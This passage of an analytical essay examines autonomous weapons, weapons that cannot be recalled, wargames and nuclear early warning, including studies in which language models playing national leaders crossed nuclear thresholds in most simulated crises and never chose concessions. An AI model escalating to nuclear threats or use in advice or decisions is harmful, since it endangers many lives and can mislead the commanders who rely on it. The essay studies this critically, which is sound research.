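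Irrevocable weapons also make promises of peace harder to believe. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink Chinese warships just before each side destroys much of the other's communications. Two weeks later there is a ceasefire, but one submersible can't be reached. It sinks a Chinese cruiser, and the peace talks collapse. Leys cites the computer scientist Jeremy Straub, who compared such weapons to the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting in remote places after 1945. Those soldiers could do little damage, so Japan's promise to stop fighting was still believable. A threat such as "stop, or I will attack" works only if the opponent also believes that stopping will prevent the attack.

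A built-in time limit is a compromise. If the submersibles disarm themselves after ten days, they commit their owner for those ten days but can't endanger a ceasefire in the third week. However, the opponent has to believe the timer will work, and might wait for it to run out.

Horowitz expects leaders to avoid such commitments because they want to control any escalation themselves. That is a good reason to doubt that governments will buy irrevocable weapons as a bargaining device. His argument is less reassuring about weapons that lack a communications link for other reasons, such as Russia's autonomous Molniya, whose designers left out the antenna. The owners of these weapons cannot call them off, and they gain no bargaining power unless the enemy knows the link is missing and has a way to avoid the attack.

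Recall can also be mutual. Schelling discusses a case raised by the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko, in which each side sends aircraft because of a false alarm and then sees the other's coming. Both sides need a plan for turning back that leaves neither exposed at any stage, and each must be able to check that the other is following it. With drones, each side can see on radar that the other's are flying home, but it can't check that their software has been ordered to hold fire, because a drone looks the same whether or not it has received the order.

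### The drone over the Strait of Hormuz

Uncrewed systems might also make crises calmer, because losing one kills nobody. The best-known example is from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone over the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered Iranian airspace, which the United States denied. American forces prepared to retaliate the next evening but called off the operation at around 7:30 p.m. Washington time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019).

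President Donald Trump said he had stopped the strike on three sites ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him about 150 people would die. He called this "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone", in a tweet that Fortune (2019) reproduces. Iran also seems to have distinguished between destroying a drone and killing people. It said it had refrained from shooting down a nearby US Navy plane with 35 people on board, according to WOAI (2019), an American radio station.

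It is unclear whether this was a recall. *Trump says he called off Iran strikes*, in The Week, cites a New York Times report that planes were already in the air. But according to the German broadcaster DW, Trump told NBC that no planes were in the air and that he had not given final approval. In either case, about a day had passed since the shootdown, and a person could still cancel the attack in the last minutes before the strikes. Software that retaliated automatically for the loss of a drone would have left no time for anyone to ask about casualties.

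According to The Algemeiner's *Trump Says He Aborted Retaliatory Strike to Spare Iranian Lives*, Iranian officials told Reuters that Trump had warned them through Oman of an imminent attack, but had also said that he opposed war and wanted talks. In public, he suggested that the shootdown had been a foolish mistake, although Iran defended it. Leys had predicted that leaders might use the possibility of an error in this way when autonomous weapons are involved, because it lets them decline to retaliate without seeming weak. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," he writes, though he adds that a government may blame the weapon's owner anyway.

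The case only weakly supports the idea that drones dampen crises. Much of it rests on Trump's own explanation, and it is odd that the casualty estimate reached him so late, since planners normally prepare one before they propose a strike. American media later reported that the United States carried out a cyberattack on Iran instead. By contrast, two days after a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor on 27 December 2019, American aircraft bombed the Iran-backed militia that Washington held responsible. The death may explain the different response, but so may six months of rising tension. Experiments that vary only whether the lost aircraft had a crew are a better test.

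Even if each drone incident is less dangerous, there may be more of them. Leys expects leaders to send drones on patrols they would consider too risky for pilots, and Iran's reported choice of target suggests that opponents will also be more willing to shoot at drones. Suppose that one crewed aircraft is shot down each year, with a 20 percent chance of causing wider fighting, and that each drone shootdown has a 4 percent chance. Drones are then safer overall only if fewer than five are shot down each year. The drone over Hormuz was unarmed, but an armed one that fired back could have killed the Iranian missile crew.

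Robots can also weaken deterrence because losing them kills no one. Schelling argued that a small American garrison abroad protects an ally because its soldiers could die in an attack, and their deaths would make it hard for the United States to stay out of the war. Leys observes that robots cannot "die heroically". An ally that sees them replace soldiers may doubt America's promise to defend it and build up its own forces, perhaps with nuclear weapons.

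### Defence at machine speed

Fast automation can also reduce what an attacker gains from surprise. If automatic guns and interceptors cut the loss from being hit first from 60 to 20, the threshold in the first example rises from 0.50 back to 0.75. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas Une Nuke*, argues that some uses of new weapons, including autonomous ones, can strengthen defence and reduce mutual suspicion, especially if arms control limits what the weapons can do as well as their number. Horowitz adds that software that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time to think. Some writers want to automate nuclear retaliation so that no surprise attack could prevent it, and *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out this argument.

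Large numbers of weapons can have a similar effect. In an example from Schelling, each attacking missile has a 50 percent chance of destroying one of the defender's, and the attacker wants to leave no more than 100. The attacker needs about 200 missiles if the defender has 200, about 800 if the defender has 400, and about 2,400 if the defender has 800. Cheap drones on hundreds of scattered trucks might be hard to eliminate for the same reason, unless an attacker can destroy the network that controls them all.

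Whether faster attack or faster defence will matter more is still disputed, and Horowitz says there is no empirical evidence to settle the question for nuclear stability. A better defence does not always make a first strike less attractive. Suppose an enemy has 100 missiles, and striking first would destroy half of them. Each missile that gets through does 1 unit of harm, and the war does another 20 units whatever happens.

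| Missiles the defence can stop | Cost of a needless war (*C*) | Loss avoided by striking first (*A*) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 20 | 50 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 1.00 |

If an enemy has 100 missiles, a defence that can stop all of them removes its owner's reason to strike first. A defence that can stop only 50 strengthens that reason, because it would fail against a full attack but could stop the missiles that survived a first strike. An automatic gun that guards a missile battery rather than a city avoids most of this problem, because it makes a surprise attack on the battery less rewarding and leaves its owner's cities as exposed to retaliation as before.

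## What wargames and simulations have found

No two automated forces have fought each other yet, so researchers use wargames and simulations to study how such a fight might spread. In a wargame, people play leaders or commanders in an imagined conflict, and umpires or written rules determine the results of their choices. More recently, researchers have given some of those roles to large language models, the software behind chatbots.

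People cite these games as evidence for three separate claims: that machines choose more aggressively than humans, that speed causes escalation, and that weapons nobody can recall cause escalation. To test the claim about speed, for example, a game has to compare fast weapons with slow ones while keeping everything else the same, and hardly any game has done that.

### One fast war at RAND

The human wargame most relevant to speed comes from the American research institute RAND. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) used it to explore how AI and autonomous systems might affect deterrence in a conventional conflict. Players could choose how autonomously their systems operated. The researchers report that the speed of the autonomous systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation in the wargame".

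This evidence is limited because it comes from one exploratory game. Nobody played the same crisis with slower systems, so the game can't show how much of the escalation came from speed and how much from the scenario or the players. Designers of games about future weapons also have no real ones to observe, so they have to decide how quickly the machines react and what they mistake for an attack. Designers who expect speed to cause accidents may write rules under which it does. The paper recommends wargaming more scenarios.

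Players also used the autonomy settings to show resolve, much as Schelling's theory would predict. This is only weak evidence against Horowitz's doubts about such commitments, because players have far less to lose than leaders do. RAND also concludes that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. The latter conclusion goes against Leys's worry about allies who see robots replace soldiers, though a single game can't settle the question.

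In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, a different RAND team (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. They wanted to know how well the vehicles would fight in a company-sized battle, not whether the battle would spread.

### Losing a drone or losing a crew

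For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran games in which national security professionals faced crises where an opponent shot down one of their aircraft. In an article for War on the Rocks, he describes the games as nearly identical, except that some teams learned they had lost a drone and others a crewed aircraft.

Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019) reports results from an early version of the study. All three teams that lost an aircrew approved strikes, and two of them also sent troops into enemy territory to recover the wreckage and the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone launched a strike, although all four wanted some kind of response. Lin-Greenberg wrote that teams often discussed the lost drones "in a relatively blasé manner".

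Seven teams is a very small sample, but all three that lost a crewed aircraft struck back, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three of the seven would have struck back whatever they had lost, chance would put all three in the crewed group only one time in 35. The size of the effect is much less certain. Even if half of all teams that lose a drone would strike back, all four would hold their fire one time in 16. Lin-Greenberg later checked the findings with a survey experiment.

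The result fits President Trump's explanation for calling off the strikes on Iran in 2019, and is better evidence than that explanation because the teams faced the same crisis. But Lin-Greenberg varied whether people had died, not how fast anyone decided or whether an attack could be cancelled, and his drones had remote pilots. The games therefore provide little evidence about an autonomous drone that shoots back, or about an encounter between two groups of such drones.

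Human wargames also have weaknesses that no single design removes. Another article in War on the Rocks lists small numbers of runs, uncontrolled differences between players, and a strong bias towards action. Players who have given up a day to manage a crisis may not want to spend it waiting. That bias should affect both of Lin-Greenberg's groups, so the difference between them can still be informative, but RAND's game had no second group for comparison.

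### Language models as leaders

Researchers can cheaply rerun the same crisis as often as they like with language models as the players. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave five models control of invented countries. According to a policy brief on the work from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, all five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases as far as using nuclear weapons.

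The most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model towards answers they prefer. This suggests that such training encourages restraint, though a single model is weak evidence. The simulation also had no human players, so it can't show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), more than a hundred national security experts played a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait. Language models then simulated teams in the same game. The scenario is unusually relevant to autonomous weapons because American forces have a new weapon that can fire automatically, and the players decide how to use it. In the second move, they learn that it has misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

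The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, but the differences varied by model. A model's aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had it simulate a discussion among the players first or simply state what the team would do. The simulated discussions contained little real interaction, and the models could not reproduce the effect of a player's background or preferences.

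So the claim that machines are more aggressive than people holds for some models, prompts and actions. The study is even less informative about recall. The researchers varied what players heard about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but they scripted the misfire and did not run a version in which someone could have aborted the shot.

### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Most of the recent headlines come from a study by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the early Cold War. One power had better technology and many more warheads, while the other had a far larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

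In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Both sides moved at the same time.

In 20 of the 21 games (95 percent), at least one side crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use, meaning a strike on a military target with a battlefield weapon. Threats to destroy cities occurred in 76 percent of the games, and full strategic nuclear war occurred in three. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing. After one side crossed the tactical threshold, the other de-escalated only 18 percent of the time by one of Payne's counts and 14 percent by another.

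### What the 95 percent counts

The 95 percent figure counts games in which at least one side crossed the tactical threshold. Counted by side, the models crossed it in 76 percent of cases, ranging from 64 percent for GPT-5.2 to 86 percent for Claude. This difference may explain why King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) calls crossing the threshold "less common" but also reports it in 95 percent of games.

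The threshold also includes two kinds of threat, because it covers every action from "Limited Nuclear Use" upwards. A model that aimed at the enemy's cities and demanded surrender had crossed it even if nobody had fired. Payne notes three cases in which a state made a strategic threat before anyone had used nuclear weapons. Unless a nuclear strike followed in those games, the share of games with an actual strike is somewhat lower than 95 percent.

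The scoring matters more because it rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and a large enough lead won the game. Until one side crossed the tactical nuclear threshold, threats against cities counted for no more than a lesser nuclear threat, so a small nuclear strike made later threats more valuable. If both sides launched a full nuclear attack in the same turn, both were destroyed, but a side that attacked alone could win. These rules give anyone playing for territory a reason to escalate that a real leader, who has to govern the country afterwards, does not have.

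The scoring can't fully explain why the models, unlike real leaders, never made even a symbolic concession. They chose to return all forces to their starting positions 45 times, and a symbolic concession would have lost only slightly more ground.

Payne's paper has no human players for comparison, so nobody knows how often people would use nuclear weapons under the same rules. Payne responds to the criticism that a Cold War setting pushed the models into Cold War behaviour by noting that each model played both countries and the three still behaved very differently. This is good evidence that the models differ, but the same rules could still have made all three more aggressive. Some of the personality he sees in the models may also come from their instructions. He calls Gemini "The Madman" because it used unpredictability as a strategy, but the briefing for one of the two countries describes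 its leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures.

### Deadlines and decision speed

Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the other nine could run to 40. Against the other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight with one. It crossed the tactical threshold in all eight appearances with a deadline and in one of six without, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. If deadlines made no difference and each appearance were independent, a split that extreme would occur about three times in 1,000.

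A deadline in these games limits the number of turns left, not the time available for each decision. The models went through the same steps of assessing, predicting and choosing with or without a deadline, and no faster in either case. The result therefore does not show that time pressure, or speed, makes machines dangerous.

A deadline also changes the incentives on the last turn, because nobody can retaliate afterward and a side that is behind loses everything. In one game, GPT-5.2's reasoning was that there was "no future turn to recover" and that the alternative to nuclear use was certain defeat. People in laboratory games also tend to stop cooperating as the last round approaches, but a real crisis rarely has a final turn that both sides know about.

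The games with deadlines also had different scenarios from those without. In one, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that their government was threatened with destruction and that "all options must be considered". The games without deadlines were about alliances and rising powers. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios for the deadlines to be the likelier cause.

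His own figures give that reply some support. The average severity of Claude's and Gemini's actions hardly changed between games with and without deadlines, so the deadline scenarios did not simply make every model more aggressive. It also means that deadlines had a large effect on only one of the three models. He mentions that GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario that did not enforce the deadline. Those rounds would isolate the deadline's effect much better, but the 21 games he lists do not include any of them.

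### Accidents that nobody could cancel

Payne's simulation included accidents, which are its closest parallel to a weapon nobody can recall. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, from signalling upwards, the game had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps more severe. The model was then told that the escalation was unintended, but its opponent saw only the action. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, on 46 turns in all.

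Accidents caused two of the three simulated strategic nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had selected a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini selected strategic war without an accident. Because accidents could only make an action more severe, they raised the escalation totals as well as adding uncertainty.

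No model told its opponent that an escalation had been a mistake, even though the instructions prompted it to consider doing so. Opponents generally took the accidents as deliberate. This is one of the study's more useful findings for autonomous weapons, because a government whose drone attacked by mistake would also have to decide whether to admit it, and the other side whether to believe the admission.

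Payne's study does not show that being unable to cancel an action causes escalation, because no version of the game let the models cancel one. He has published his code, so others could add that option and rerun the games. A working recall order would have prevented the two accidental attacks on cities, but in one of those games it would only have restored GPT-5.2's original order for several nuclear strikes. The calculation about recall and early launches suggests that the models might also take more risks if they knew they could cancel accidents.

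### More models and far more runs

The nearest thing to a follow-up is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which used multiple-choice questions instead of a game. The researchers gave eight language models 151 scenarios written by experts on international relations. They varied which country the model advised, added sentences that raised the pressure, and asked every version five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the models could do nothing, or threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force.

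Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of these answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 percent depending on the model. Part of the gap between these nuclear-use rates and Payne's 95 percent exists because Payne counted games rather than individual answers. A 15-turn game involves 30 choices. If each had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include at least one nuclear strike.

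The rest of the gap probably comes from the studies' designs. Jensen and colleagues gave the models no opponent, no score and no history of earlier turns. Both studies tested GPT-5.2. In Jensen's, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a strategic strike raised the model's share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by only 4.2 percentage points. An alarming description alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why it crossed the nuclear threshold in all of Payne's deadline games. The deadline, the scoring or its opponents' behaviour must have added a good deal.

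The benchmark also shows that a single run reveals little. Models gave the same answer to an escalation question in all five runs only 43 percent of the time, and in 24 percent of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's tournament is too small to average out such variation within a particular matchup and scenario. Greater consistency did not always mean more restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9 percent.

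The country the models advised affected their answers more than the wording did. Averaged across all the models, nuclear threats and nuclear use made up 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. They also had no human answers for comparison. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models picked it 19 percent of the time.

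### Why models might escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that the models' training text may explain this. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, while much less has been written on how to accept a defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and they express their doubts in private, where those doubts don't become part of the published text that models learn from.

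The explanation is plausible, and the benchmark gives it a little support. In a sample of answers that its researchers read closely, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its declared policy of not using nuclear weapons first, so the models do draw on published doctrine. But nobody has tested the idea by changing what a model reads. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of both 2024 studies, as saying, "It’s almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation". She also said that the reason is unknown.

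Payne thinks training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 restrained, but that the restraint no longer held when defeat was near. This is nearly the opposite of the hypothesis Panda and Reddie also attribute to him, that such training makes models more likely to escalate. The 2024 result, in which the model without such training escalated the most, fits Payne's view.

Their main objection is that a game without people is not really a wargame, because wargames exist to study human judgement. They argue that a contest between language models provides information about the models instead. Payne is more hopeful, and thinks simulations could help to explore real crises once researchers know where models reason like people and where they don't. This brings his position closer to theirs, because finding that out requires human players. So far only Lamparth and colleagues have made a direct comparison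 of this kind.

### What a test of speed or recall would need

| Study | Players | Size | What the researchers compared | Did decision speed vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | People | One wargame | No second game | Fast systems, with no slower version |
| Lin-Greenberg | Security professionals | Seven teams in an early count | Loss of a drone or of a crew | No |
| Rivera and colleagues | Language models | Five models | Different models | No |
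| Lamparth and colleagues | Experts and language models | Over 100 experts | People and models, prompts, facts about the weapon | No |
| Payne | Language models | 21 games | Models, scenarios, turn limits | No, only the number of turns |
| Jensen and colleagues | Language models | About 380,000 answers | Models, countries, wording | No |

None of these studies compared players who could cancel an attack with players who could not. The argument that irrevocable weapons cause escalation may be sound, but these studies are not experimental evidence for it.

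A proper test with people would be expensive. Suppose half of all games escalate when the weapons are fast and 30 percent when they are slow. Researchers would need about 90 games at each speed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. With five experts per game, that is 900 experts. Testing recall as well would not require more games, since half the games at each speed could include a recall order, but measuring whether recall matters more at high speed would take many more.

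Language models would make it practical to run enough games, but a model playing a president is a poor stand-in for software guiding a weapon. The model reads a description of a crisis and picks an action such as "Nuclear Threat". A drone's software classifies sensor data and follows a rule about what to attack, and does not consider credibility or national decline. Payne's results therefore can't show how two swarms would react to each other, and even perfect restraint in a language model would not make either swarm safer.

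The results are more relevant to software that advises commanders. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026), but he added that such models already help shape human strategists' discussions. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), he predicts that armed forces will soon use them in combat decisions too, at lower levels of escalation. The Pentagon's Maven system already comes close to this. A model that often suggests threats and never suggests a concession could influence a commander even if a person makes every decision, especially since people readily follow a machine's advice. None of these studies measured that influence by giving a human player a language model's advice.

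For weapons, the more direct experiment would be to run the control software itself. An armed force could set two copies of its swarm software against each other in a simulator thousands of times and measure whether each response tends to be larger than the one before. It could then slow the software down or add a recall order and run the same encounters again to measure how each change affects escalation.

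## Nuclear forces: bombers that can be recalled and missiles that cannot

The leaders in Payne's simulated crises could not cancel a nuclear strike that the game had started by accident. Real leaders couldn't cancel a ballistic missile strike either, but in the 1950s the US Air Force worked out how to send nuclear bombers towards their targets and still be able to recall them.

### Bombers that turned round by default

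By 1958 the U.S. Air Force feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground while leaders were still deciding what to do. Its *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* describes a remedy called "Fail Safe". Crews would take off on a warning and fly towards their targets, but turn back at a set point unless they had received a "go" word. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, an article from the period, adds that the point varied with each mission and that crews who got the order had to check it several times before going on. If the alarm was false, headquarters would probably recall them long before they reached the point. Turning back at the point was a lost-link rule rather than a recall, because crews did it without receiving any message.

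In Air Force tests, the go word reached 95 percent of the aircraft. Suppose 100 bombers take off on a false alarm. If their crews had orders to attack unless told to stop, and the stop order also reached 95 percent, five crews would go on to bomb the Soviet Union. Under Fail Safe, crews turn back unless they receive the go word, so all 100 would return. The drawback is that in a real war, five crews would turn back by mistake.

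For three months in late 1958, B-52s carrying nuclear weapons flew round the clock from a base in Maine. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, crews received frequent radio messages that needed no answer, and only a different message would have committed them to combat. The routine messages let crews check that the radio link worked without transmitting anything themselves.

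Launching the bombers on a false alarm carried some risk, although the memorandum said it would not carry "the slightest risk". Soviet radar operators could not know what orders the crews had, and B-52s on airborne alert crashed with hydrogen bombs on board in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. But the memorandum's contrast with missiles was sound. The Air Force expected its future warning radars to report false targets, and did not want to respond by launching missiles that "could not be turned back".

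### Why a missile keeps going

An intercontinental missile's engines burn for only the first few minutes of a half-hour flight. The warheads then coast through space with no means of turning back, so recall is physically impossible. An abort would have to disarm or destroy them, but operational missiles apparently have no receiver for such an order.

American safeguards come earlier. War on the Rocks describes the permissive action link, a lock that stops a warhead from arming until someone enters the right code. After the president gives the order, speed takes priority. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) describes how a war room, normally the Pentagon's, encodes the order and sends it straight to the submarines, bombers and missile crews. He writes that the system "was designed to speedily enable, not block, such use".

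The United States also keeps its strategic missiles aimed at the open ocean from day to day, according to the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*. A missile launched by accident would probably land in the water. This precaution doesn't help if a false warning leads a crew to launch at a real target.

### A command to destroy missiles in flight

In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990), Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed adding a destruct command. He pointed out that a 1971 agreement already obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to try to disable or destroy a nuclear weapon launched by accident. He searched archives and asked officials, but found no government study of how to do it.

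In his scheme, satellites or sensors near the silo detect a launch, and a control centre checks whether anyone with authority ordered it. If nobody did, the centre sends a coded number through a satellite to the warhead, which destroys itself in space. The centre also tells the target country where to look, so that it can see that the warhead has been destroyed.

Frankel cited the destruct devices on test missiles as evidence that this was feasible. A safety officer used similar devices to destroy the space shuttle Challenger's boosters after the shuttle broke apart in 1986. But these examples are limited evidence, because a safety officer watches a planned launch from close by and acts in the first few minutes. Frankel thought that detecting an unexpected launch and judging whether it was legitimate could easily take longer than the engines burn, so the order would usually have to reach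 warheads that had already separated from the rocket. He calculated that a transmitter of only 12 watts on a satellite in high orbit would be strong enough.

It was harder to prove to the target country that the warhead was gone. Disarming it would be cheapest, but outsiders could not see that it had happened, and a conventional explosion might be faked. Frankel suggested having the warhead set off a deliberately small nuclear explosion, whose X-rays other satellites would detect. This seems the weakest part of the scheme, because a nuclear explosion in space could look like the start of an attack on satellites.

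Military commanders worried most that an enemy would steal the codes. General Thomas Power, who ran the American bomber and missile force until 1964, objected that any recall or self-destruct device would let well-informed agents "dud" the weapon. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* quotes him and also the journalist Eric Schlosser, who wrote that Power's command refused to put destruct devices on operational missiles because it feared the Soviets would detonate them all in flight.

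Frankel convincingly answers the objection that an enemy could guess the code. A code of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so an enemy allowed 100 tries would succeed about one time in 43 million. He proposed splitting each code between several sites to guard against theft. As a last resort, leaders who had irrevocably decided on war could send a second code that permanently switched off the destruct receiver.

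That last resort is unavailable when an abort might matter most, after leaders have launched on a warning that may be false. They have to leave the receivers on so that they can still abort the strike. An enemy who had stolen the codes could then attack, wait for the retaliation and destroy the missiles in flight. Frankel accepts that the switch-off code does not suit launches on warning.

The ability to abort missiles in flight could strengthen or weaken deterrence. Frankel argues that it would give leaders about 20 minutes of flight time to check a warning, which would make their threat to launch on warning more believable to an enemy. He also concedes that a president might "play chicken" with missiles in the air, though he doubts it. The earlier calculation about recall supports the worry, because leaders who can cancel an attack have less reason to wait before starting it. The target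 country's satellites would also detect the launch within about a minute, and if hundreds of missiles were on their way, it might well retaliate before anyone aborted them.

The system would also depend on a link that a nuclear attack might destroy. Frankel answers that an accident would most likely happen when there was no all-out attack and communications still worked. If the link failed, the missile would continue to its target, as it does now. Giving missiles the bombers' rule, under which the attack ends if no radio signal arrives, would be safer in a false alarm. But a nuclear power seems unlikely to accept it, because an enemy could save its cities by jamming the signal.

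The proposal is therefore strong for one stray missile but weak for a large launch on a false warning. Frankel found that retired submarine commanders disliked destruct devices, but less than they disliked locks that could stop them from firing.

### The minutes left to a leader

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15 minutes, or less. Satellites detect the heat of the launch almost at once. Ground radars detect a land-based missile only once it rises high enough above the horizon, perhaps 12 minutes into its flight. The following round numbers are illustrative.

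| | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 12 min |
| Satellite detects and reports the launch | 1 min | 1 min |
| Wait for radar to confirm it | 11 min | 2 min |
| Officers assess it, reach the leader and explain | 6 min | 6 min |
| Send the order and get missiles out of their silos | 5 min | 5 min |
| **Left for the decision** | **7 min** | **−2 min** |

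Seven minutes is close to the usual public estimates of how long an American president would have to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

A leader who acted on the satellite report alone would have 18 minutes against the land-based missile and none against the other. But checking with radar greatly reduces the risk of acting on a false alarm. Suppose a real attack would come once in 1,000 years, and satellites raise a serious false alarm once every five years. There would then be 200 false alarms for every real one, so a given alarm would have about a 0.5 percent chance of being real. If radar wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000, and its errors are independent of the satellites', an alarm confirmed by radar is about 83 percent likely to be real.

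The deadline applies only to weapons that the attack could destroy. Submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours later, so a country that has them can choose to wait. The 2022 review says that American forces can launch during an attack but do not rely on doing so. The American officer William Odom had earlier advised dropping this option from the war plan, partly because the resulting explosions might destroy American missiles that followed. Officials disregarded his advice, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

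### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air-defence headquarters in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, missile crews received a preliminary warning, and the president's airborne command post left the ground without him. Officers then contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that none had detected anything. By most accounts this took about six minutes. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computers.

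This alarm ended because the officers had time to check sensors whose reports did not pass through the faulty computer. Doubting the picture on the screens would have helped less, because the test scenario looked the way everyone expected a real attack to look.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a satellite warning centre south of Moscow when the system reported an American missile launch, followed by four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Tensions were high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later attributed the warning to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

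Petrov could not check the warning against a second sensor, because radar could not yet have detected the missiles. He later said that he distrusted the new system and that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, but that he had been far from certain. Unlike the crew of the Vincennes, he noticed what did not fit. Radar detected nothing in the minutes that followed, which confirmed his doubt.

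Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but it would not have exposed the false alarm in Colorado, where the screens showed far more than five missiles. It would also have led him to dismiss a real attack with a handful of missiles meant to cripple Soviet command. It is unclear how close either alarm came to causing a war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors might have waited for radar even if he had passed the warning on as genuine, whereas software programmed to retaliate on any warning rated highly reliable would not have waited.

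### Faster warning and faster advice

Armed forces are now adding AI to the systems that produce such warnings. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, September 2026) reports that the Pentagon is seeking software to reduce confusion in missile defence. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of that report, *Пентагон хоче ШІ для ППО, який аналізуватиме ракети й дрони* (2026), the software should combine radar, satellite and intelligence data and give operators a warning, with a confidence level, within five seconds and preferably two.

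The project is for air and missile defence, not nuclear command. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) discusses it as an example of what AI could do for early warning. The paper also describes software from the defence company Northrop Grumman that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. Other programs could compare a suspected launch with the heat signatures of earlier ones, or detect a faulty sensor.

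Better warning could give a leader more time. In the table, machines need only a minute to detect and report the launch, so making them faster would save little. Software that explained the situation clearly might save more. If it cut the six minutes for assessment and briefing to four, the leader would have nine minutes instead of seven against a land-based missile, but still none against the submarine's missile.

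Reducing false alarms would probably help more than delivering alarms faster. If software removed nine in ten false alarms, the chance that an unconfirmed alarm in the earlier example was real would rise from 0.5 percent to about 5 percent, which is still a very poor basis for launching missiles.

Automation shortens the time for a decision when it makes people skip a check. Staff who see a high confidence score on a single display may not wait for the radar. An adviser program could also present options before anyone has asked whether the attack is real. The confidence score would be especially hard to trust because nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to train or test the software on. Agahi adds that such systems may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat.

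Merging satellite and radar reports in one program creates a further risk, because an error in the program can make both seem to agree. Patriot crews in Iraq seemed to confirm each other's false tracks in a similar way. The officers in 1979 found the mistake because they could telephone the sensor stations. A nuclear command that uses software to merge reports would need to keep the originals separate and accessible.

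*Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), states that AI improves strategic warning but may also raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation.

### Conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces

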